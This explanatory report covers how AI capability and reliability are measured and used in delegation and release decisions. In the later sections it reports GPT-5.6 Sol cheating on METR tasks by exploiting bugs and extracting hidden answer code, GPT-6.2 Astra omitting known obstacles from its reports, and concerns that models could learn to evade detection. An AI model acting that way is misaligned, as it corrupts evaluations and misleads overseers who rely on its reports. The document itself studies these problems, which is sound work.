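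The region can also shrink when the tasks change. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore train assessors on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, then test them on held-back MMLU-Pro questions and on a different benchmark, BIG-Bench-Hard.

### Declining, checking and routing

When a task falls outside the operating region, a company can decline it, give it to a person, have a person check the system's output, or send it to another system.

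Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how good the reviewer is. Suppose a success is still worth 1, a failure is worth −19, and each check subtracts 0.2. A mistake the reviewer catches does no harm and brings no benefit, and the reviewer never rejects good work. The table shows the best choice for different chances of success.

| Share of mistakes the reviewer catches | Keep the task from the system | Use the system and check | Use the system unchecked |
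| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | Below 20% | 20% to 98.9% | Above 98.9% |
| 90% | Below 72% | 72% to 98.8% | Above 98.8% |
| 50% | Below 92% | 92% to 97.9% | Above 97.9% |

A perfect reviewer makes even a weak system usable, but a reviewer who misses half the mistakes adds very little, because the system then has to be nearly good enough to work alone. A company that plans to rely on human review should therefore measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch.

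*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that judging an output is easier than predicting it. But if an agent can send payments or delete files, a check after the action is too late. Pacchiardi and colleagues also bar assessors from using the system's output, partly so that the system can't influence the assessor with a convincing wrong answer. They warn that having an assessor could make people trust a system too much.

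A system could also decline tasks on its own, but common tests give developers little reason to build one that does. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a model that guesses will outscore an equally able one that admits uncertainty.

Stating a confidence target would remove this incentive, but the model also has to learn to follow the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier training method that failed to produce different behavior at different targets. It proposes a new method, RLEC, to teach models to directly adjust whether they answer or decline. If such training proves dependable, a hospital and a games company could use the same model with different targets.

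Routing means choosing a system for each task. If a bad summary counts as a loss of 1, the law office should send short contracts to Steady and long ones to Patchy, for a net gain of 868, compared with 700 from Patchy alone. If a bad summary counts as a loss of 19, Steady should still get the short contracts, but the long ones should go to a lawyer. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that many routers pick the system most likely to succeed without estimating how likely it is to succeed. This is fine for low-risk work, but in high-stakes work even the best system may fall below the cut-off.

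### Whether easy tasks are safe tasks

The simplest operating region would be "easy tasks". Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for such a region in 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM. The study, which predates ADeLe, used addition, anagrams, geography and science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting data. The researchers surveyed people on how difficult each kind of question seemed, and asked the models each question in 15 wordings.

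People's sense of difficulty was a useful guide, because the models were generally right less often on questions that people found harder. But the models made errors at almost every level of difficulty. No LLaMA model got even 60% right at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear improvement on easy ones. The one near-exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

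The models also became worse at declining to answer. Early ones often gave no usable answer, which made the failure obvious. Later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer, and they were rarely more likely to decline harder questions. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge the models' answers, the people often accepted wrong ones. The models and the people checking them both made few errors only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. People can easily check an anagram by comparing the letters, but they have to look up a fact about a distant city.

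These results are dated, since the newest models in the study are from 2023. The study also left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Most of the human participants were not experts, so specialists might catch more errors in their own fields.

Reasoning models still have this problem. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers tested them on simple counting, logic and travel-planning problems with adjustable length and other settings. The models consistently failed on some of these, partly because they took statistical shortcuts or lost track of long texts. The researchers also rewrote famous puzzles to make the answers trivial, but making a task easier did not necessarily improve performance. A model may recognise the famous puzzle and miss the change.

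More recent models have large gaps in vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting tangled loops, with five examples of each. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5% despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. This is a small test of one type of skill, so it can't show how common such gaps are. But a manager who gave these models every task that people find easy would include some that the models nearly always fail.

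The six models also tended to solve different problems. Routing could therefore help if an assessor could predict which model would succeed on each image.

### Getting the same result twice

The delegation rule also needs a success rate that holds up when people repeat or reword a task. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment, running each one three times. Most were highly accurate when they finished the job, but several that looked excellent on one run failed completely on another. This inconsistency mattered more for practical use than differences in average accuracy.

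Small changes in wording have a similar effect. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires success across subtly different versions of an instruction. For one type of instruction, GPT-5 dropped from 96.0% to 88.0% and the smaller Qwen3-32B from 83.1% to 40.0%. The stricter score is not a success rate per attempt, so a company can't use it directly in the delegation rule. The drops still show that success on one wording is weak evidence that a system will succeed on another.

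Rabanser and colleagues tracked such problems across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each agent five times on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They also reworded the instructions, simulated technical faults and afterwards asked each agent how confident it was. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, much less than accuracy did.

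Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, such as those about checking a customer's identity. They also got better at telling their successes from their failures on the customer service tasks, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the latest models got worse. A company may therefore still not know which results to check. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

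These findings come from two benchmarks, each with one set-up, and another language model judged the rule-breaking. They are still a good reason not to infer reliability from accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a restricted pilot to real work. They would also set higher minimums for agents that act alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable without that review.

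### A worked case: six systems and 18 kinds of office work

Prunty and colleagues tried to build a practical tool for choosing which work to give to AI. Ideally, they would have rated the demands of real workplace tasks on the same scales as the systems' abilities, but they decided that this was rarely feasible because employees would have to rate too many tasks and few suitable collections of workplace tasks exist. Instead, they asked employees how important each ability was for their work.

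#### Profiling the systems

The researchers started with 18 abilities relevant to general work and wrote a rubric for each, following ADeLe's method. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated the demands of every item in the battery. Their ratings barely agreed for attention and for memory for future errands, so the researchers dropped those two abilities. They then merged the remaining 16 into eight dimensions, because items that required one ability often required certain others. The final battery had 19,535 items.

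They used a measurement layout to estimate each system's levels from its right and wrong answers. This layout combines the margins between abilities and demands with a "soft minimum", which gives the most weight to the weakest one. For example, if a system is two levels above one demand and two below another, a plain average gives a 50% chance of success. Using only the weaker ability gives 12%, and the soft minimum gives 21%. (These figures leave out a constant that the model adds to every item.)

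The researchers first tested the method on 20 synthetic agents with known profiles. They simulated each agent's answers and tried to work out its abilities from them.

| Correlation between true and estimated values | Separate constant for each agent | One constant shared by all agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape of the profile (relative strengths and weaknesses) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Overall level | 0.12 | 0.98 |
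| Ranking of agents by suitability for work | 0.14 | 0.91 |

The method recovered the shape of the profiles well whether or not the agents shared a constant, but it could recover their overall level only when they did. With separate constants, the level is ambiguous because raising all of an agent's abilities by one level and lowering its constant by one gives the same predictions. A shared constant gives all the agents the same reference point.

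The test was easy in an important respect, because Prunty and colleagues used the same model to create the answers and to analyse them. They acknowledge that this can't show whether real systems behave as the model assumes. The synthetic agents also all had the same constant, so the test couldn't show whether real systems share one.

The researchers then profiled three Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro) and three OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini). The table shows the average level across all six.

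| Ability | Share of items that require it | Average estimated level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 99% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 42% | 4.08 |
| Language | 100% | 4.02 |
| Information integration and control | 100% | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory (memory for events) | 50% | 3.23 |
| Action planning and simulation | 94% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 1.22 |
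| Object permanence | 36% | 0.29 |

All six profiles had a similar shape. Gemini 3.1 Pro was strongest overall, largely because of planning, where it reached 4.25 and the next-best model reached 2.37. The levels depend on the shared constant, so they are not pass marks. The general knowledge figure is an extrapolation because it is higher than any demand in the battery, which had no level 5 items.

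#### Asking employees what matters

Of 539 people who answered a questionnaire, 410 passed the quality checks, and they worked in six areas, from warehouses to programming. Each person chose the five most important of 18 work activities, such as problem solving or building rapport. For each chosen activity, they then designed a "robot helper" by picking five abilities and dividing 100 points among them. Abilities they did not pick got zero points.

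The researchers used the average points as importance weights. To score a system for an activity, they multiply the system's level on each ability by that ability's share of the total weight, then add the results. (On the scale used in the table, this sum is the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean.) For example, suppose a system has levels of 5 in knowledge, 4 in language and 1 in planning, and the weights for an activity are 50%, 40% and 10%. The suitability score is 2.5 + 1.6 + 0.1 = 4.2.

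Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest for all 18 activities, at about 4.1 to 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash was consistently second, at 3.3 to 4.1, and the other four systems scored between 1.7 and 3.4. The order hardly changed between activities because employees gave high weights to planning, knowledge, memory and language in almost every kind of work. The score is therefore more useful for choosing among these six systems than for choosing which tasks to give one of them.

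Prunty and colleagues looked for the most promising uses by multiplying suitability by the importance of the activity. Research, administration and data analysis scored highest. They also ran a case study with 35 employees of one company, where communicating and research looked most promising. Problem solving and computer use mattered a lot there, but the systems were less suited to them.

These priorities leave out the harm of a failure, so they can't replace the delegation rule. An important activity gets a higher priority, even though mistakes in it may be especially harmful. The case study also defined "suited" as above the median for the activities on the chart, so some activities would count as suited even if every system were bad at all of them.

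#### From a shortlist to a pilot

Prunty and colleagues say their score is comparative. It ranks candidates for a pilot, but does not estimate the chance of success or test whether a system meets a task's demands. The system in the example above would score 4.2 whether the activity needed level 1 or level 4 planning, although it would probably fail at level 4. Prunty and colleagues compare the score to an aptitude assessment, which helps an employer shortlist applicants but doesn't remove the need for a probationary period.

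The questionnaire also has weaknesses, because people may not notice abilities they use automatically, such as keeping track of objects, and an AI system may do the same job differently from a person. The battery was mostly text and tested models without the tools and external memory that could make up for some of their weaknesses.

A pilot can estimate the success rate that the delegation rule needs, but a high cut-off takes many tasks to confirm. To be 95% confident that a system succeeds more than 95% of the time, a company would need to see 59 successes in a row, or only one failure in 93 tasks. It would need that many tasks of each kind it wanted to treat separately, and the tasks would have to be typical of the real work.

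## Single-number measures of general capability as warning signs

A single number for a system's general capability can serve as a warning sign, much as a patient's temperature does for a doctor. A temperature reading can't identify an illness, but it costs almost nothing, the doctor can compare it with yesterday's, and a high one is a reason to order better tests. A single capability score hides the strengths and weaknesses that a capability profile would show, so it is a poor guide to which tasks to hand over. But it can show that new models are improving faster than expected, which is a reason to run slower and more expensive tests for particular dangers.

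A single-number measure has to stay comparable for years to be useful as a warning, but individual benchmarks soon saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index handles this by linking old benchmarks to new ones. METR's time horizon uses human working time as its unit, and ARC-AGI-3 tests systems on games they have never seen.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This is cheap because it mostly reuses test results that already exist. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

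expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. This formula is much like the margin formula in a measurement layout, but it uses one general ability instead of many.

The index can compare models that never took the same easy test. Suppose, for example, that every benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and the oldest has a difficulty of 130.

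1. An early model scores 73% on the oldest benchmark, which puts the model at 140.
2. The early model scores 50% on a newer benchmark, so the newer benchmark's difficulty is also 140.
3. A later model scores 88% on the newer benchmark, which puts the later model at 160.

The later model is 20 points ahead of the early one, although nobody ran the later model on the oldest benchmark. The real calculation estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Epoch AI first rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and corrects for benchmarks with a known share of faulty questions.

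The index's units are arbitrary. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5, at medium effort, gets 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. At these rates, a year of progress equals roughly three-quarters of the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

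For safety, a change in how fast a general capability score rises matters more than the score itself, because it may be an early sign that AI is speeding up AI research. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures clearly accelerated around when reasoning models arrived in 2024. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much outside tasks with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics, which developers can easily train models on.

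A high ECI score also doesn't mean that a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from its own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. One number can't describe uneven abilities either. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both.

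### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests leading AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its measure has a unit that people can picture. The *time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure for its suite of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity:

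1. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task, and uses expert estimates or trial runs where it has no reliable times.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

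The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A 50% horizon also does not mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

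The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Extrapolating from those two points with a logistic curve gives a horizon of only about five minutes at 95%, the cut-off in the earlier delegation example. METR doesn't publish horizons at very high success rates because it would need many more short tasks to measure them. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a system can be left alone with 12-hour tasks.

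In 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. By May 2026, METR had added a notice that its task suite gave unreliable results above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, was METR's next update. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

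The models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results from inside companies are lower too. iXBT reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. So the 50% horizon on these tasks is at most a few hours. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

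Naam is right about the level. METR itself says its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that agents do worse on messy ones. The growth rate is harder to judge, because OpenAI's staff may have given their agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. By OpenAI's own figures, success on two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled within the year. Such a measure can give a useful warning even if it is a bad guide to deployment.

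The horizon also depends on how long the tasks are taken to require for humans. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous forum author, tested several ways of handling uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

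Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the fast growth in earlier years.

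### How much warning a trend gives

Suppose a developer decides that it needs stronger safeguards before its models reach a 50% horizon of 160 hours, which is four working weeks, and its best model is now at 16 hours. A tenfold increase takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings. The lead time depends on which trend continues:

| Time per doubling | Basis | Time from 16 to 160 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | METR's estimate for models since 2024 | About 10 months |
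| 3.6 months | Reports of METR's November 2026 update | About 12 months |
| 4 months | A common reading of the recent trend | About 13 months |
| 196 days | METR's full series since 2019 | About 21 months |

The 89-day and 196-day figures come from METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*. Both use the same measurements and differ only in how far back the trend goes.

The date also shifts if the starting point is wrong. If the true horizon today is 2.3 times higher or lower than 16 hours, the date moves earlier or later by 1.2 doublings, which is nearly five months if each doubling takes four months. A cautious developer would plan for about eight months of warning instead of the 13 in the table.

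Measuring uses up some of the lead time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model on an existing suite, and building a new suite takes far longer. A little over six months passed between METR's notice about the 16-hour limit and the November update. At four months per doubling, horizons would have roughly tripled in that time. Evaluators therefore have to start building longer tasks well before the best models can do the current ones.

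### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

Models may do well on familiar kinds of task because developers trained them on similar ones. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure how well a system copes with something new. Each environment is a turn-based game without instructions, and the system has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. People can solve all the environments. The score also depends on how many actions the system uses, compared with a baseline from tests on about 500 members of the public.

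ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different results for the same model on the same day, depending on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the test. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. The table shows four of the six reasoning settings, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

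| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. OpenAI's adapter was also cheaper.

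Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large jump. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the set-up matters, using the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

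The Standard harness is better for tracking progress, because a change in the score must come from the model. The Provider Adapter result is a better basis for precautions, because customers and attackers can use the features that produce it. If a company had promised to run closer tests on any model that scored above 80%, Astra would have triggered them on one harness but not the other. Such a rule has to specify the harness or use the highest score testers can get.

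Astra scored 99.9% on that harness, which leaves later models almost no room to show improvement. ARC Prize considers the result a major advance but does not claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations. ARC Prize is already working on what the next version of the benchmark should test.

### When the model cheats on the test

METR has used time horizons to support judgments about particular models. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This was in line with the trend, and METR concluded that the model was an improvement that posed a low risk of automating AI research or copying itself beyond human control.

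The next case was much messier. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same basic agent set-up. In some runs the model exploited bugs to learn about a task's hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

| How METR treats cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
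| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts it as failure (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

The lowest and highest estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. None of the three scoring rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure understates the model's capability if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success overstates its capability if it cheated because it was stuck. Discarding the cheating runs removes several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

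METR did not regard any of the three numbers as robust, but it still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is a reasonable use of coarse measures, but it works only while models stay close to the trend, and a warning system most needs to catch a model that breaks sharply away from it.

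The cheating was also a safety finding, because it revealed a propensity that the horizon was not designed to measure. METR took some comfort in OpenAI having noticed and reported such behavior, but said it might worry more if future models misbehaved less visibly, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

### Anthropic's yardstick for research speed

If AI speeds up AI research, the lead times in the earlier table are too long. Doubling the pace of progress would cut a 13-month warning to less than seven months. In its safety policy, Anthropic therefore uses a sustained doubling of research speed caused by AI as a yardstick for dramatic acceleration.

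METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure this so far. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

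The yardstick counts only the part of the speed-up that is due to AI. METR put this at around 80%, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the ends of the confidence interval. The central estimate is below two, but the speed-up would be larger compared with research without any AI, because the baseline period already included some help from AI.

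People with access to similar evidence have disagreed about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought these models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. After the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating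 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Arguing over whether the figure is 1.97 or 2.03 is pointless with a margin of error this wide. A developer that wants a warning should act when the interval includes the threshold, because by the time the whole interval is above it, the acceleration may have been under way for months.

Other evidence is even less precise. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight because employees had given them little thought, and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey that had too few respondents and poorly framed questions.

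Outsiders also see the warning late. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included models not yet released. Anthropic cut from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his promise of a further report on where Anthropic stands relative to its own policy.

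OpenAI has proposed *perplexity* as a measure that companies could share. It shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. Perplexity can reflect efficiency gains that training compute, which EU law uses as a stand-in for capability, would not show. But Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it covers only the first stage of training and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's published figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, so a regulator who watched only perplexity would have missed nearly all the progress from reasoning training.

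### Safety scores that rise with capability

Measures of general capability can also be used to check what safety benchmarks measure. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of their general capability. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with both general capability and training compute. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

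An invented example shows how to correct for this. Suppose that, across existing models, scores on a truthfulness test rise by 2 percentage points for each point on the ECI. A new model is 10 points higher on the index and scores 22 percentage points higher on the test. General progress would explain 20 of those 22 points, which leaves at most 2 as evidence of better safety work.

The correlated tests have some value. If a more capable model gives fewer false answers because it knows more, its users still benefit. But developers will probably get those improvements anyway, so Ren and colleagues wanted safety research to focus on goals that are empirically separable from general capability.

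Later results on agents suggest that some of the most important safety properties are separable in this way. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much less than accuracy over two years. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than earlier public models, although it was among the most capable. Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. These separate observations do not repeat the 2024 analysis, but in each case a rising capability score would have been a poor guide to the system's behavior.

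## Capability thresholds in developers' release decisions

Since 2023, many leading AI companies have published policies that set out some of what they will do as their models' general scores rise. Most of these policies use *capability thresholds*, which are predefined levels of capability at which the company must take further action. Setting the rule before seeing the test results makes it harder for a company to explain them away.

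METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. "Frontier" models are the most capable models available at a given time. The policies most often cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that take over AI research.

### From a named harm to a fixed response

For biological weapons, a developer might build its rule in five steps:

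1. *Name the harm.* A small group releases a dangerous pathogen.
2. *State the capability that would enable it.* The model can help someone with basic scientific training to make and use a known biological weapon.
3. *Choose tests.* Nobody can safely test this directly, so testers use harmless tasks that need the same skills, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure.
4. *Set a threshold with a margin.* The developer picks a score safely below the level that experts consider dangerous.
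5. *Fix the response.* If the model reaches that score, the developer must add safeguards before release and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves.

Several companies have two or more thresholds for the same harm. These are three of their definitions, slightly shortened. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
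| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (policy version 2.2) | CBRN-3: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy CBRN weapons | CBRN-4: substantially helps the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states |
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
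| Microsoft | High: meaningfully helps an expert with a new threat, or a medium-skilled person with a known one | Critical: meaningfully helps an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person |

A model can pass the first threshold without reaching the second. For example, it might teach a biology student a great deal but be no help to a state laboratory. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach its High threshold, and also during development for those that reach Critical.

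The definitions depend on what the company compares the model with. OpenAI compares the model's help with what a novice could do using the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Suppose that four successive models raise a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, 3%, 4% and then 5%. A developer that compared each model only with its predecessor could call every one-point increase negligible, even though the fourth model makes success five times as likely as it was at the fixed baseline.

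The margin in step 4 has to cover whatever may change before the next test. Suppose biologists think a model becomes dangerous when it scores 40% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The developer expects users to find better prompts after release, worth up to 5 points, and expects further training to add up to 8 points before it tests again. It should therefore act at 40 − 5 − 8 = 27%. A model that scores 30% would trigger the response, although it is below the danger level. With a wider margin, the developer misses fewer dangerous models but spends more time and money on harmless ones.

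All twelve policies describe safeguards for deployment, and eleven describe security for model weights. Fewer state when the company would halt a deployment (nine) or halt development (eight). Nine set capability thresholds, but only seven commit the company to elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full capability during testing. This is the most worrying gap, because a company can make almost any model appear to fall below a threshold by testing it badly.

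### A cheap test before the expensive ones

A thorough test for weapons skills is slow, and a small company's model may be years behind the best. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for such companies to adapt, therefore begins with a cheap stage. The company treats its model as safe, at least from catastrophic risk, as long as three conditions hold:

- The model scores below a set level on every one of several general benchmarks. METR calls this the General Capability Threshold.
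- It scores below a set level on every one of several cheap benchmarks linked to particular hazards. METR calls these the Pre-Hazard Thresholds.
- The company has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any condition fails, the company has to start the second stage, which consists of intensive tests for specific hazards.

The template contains no actual threshold scores. METR left a blank beside each benchmark for the company to fill in, and listed the scores of known models and human experts as a guide. These are some of them:

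| Benchmark | What it is for | Reference scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | General capability | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.3%, GPT-4o 85.7% |
| MATH | General capability | GPT-4o 76.6% |
| HumanEval | General capability | GPT-4o 91.0% |
| ProtocolQA | Biological and other weapons | Human expert 79%, GPT-4o 57.4% |
| BioLP-Bench | Biological and other weapons | Average expert 38.4%, GPT-4o 20% |
| LiveCodeBench | Automated AI research | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

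Suppose a company sets thresholds of 80% on MMLU and 15% on BioLP-Bench. A model that scores 76% and 9% stays in the stage that takes fewer resources. A model that scores 76% and 17% moves out of that stage because it exceeds the BioLP-Bench threshold, even though its MMLU score is the same.

METR suggests setting the general threshold below the best models of early 2024. Fixing the date means that a company doesn't stay exempt just because its rivals have moved further ahead. Saturated benchmarks are also less of a problem here than elsewhere, since the company only needs to know whether its model is clearly weaker than those of early 2024. The condition about training data covers narrow models that know a lot of biology and little else, a danger that general scores would miss.

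In the second stage, the company looks for tasks that are necessary for the harm but that the model can't do. The model has to fail them even after testers have retrained it, given it the best available tools and tried running several copies together. If the model could help with chemical or biological weapons, the company needs security that would stop most criminal groups and insiders from stealing the weights. It also needs safeguards before outsiders can use the model. If the model could automate AI research, the company needs security against nation-state hackers, and a written argument that the model is safe before its own staff can use it.

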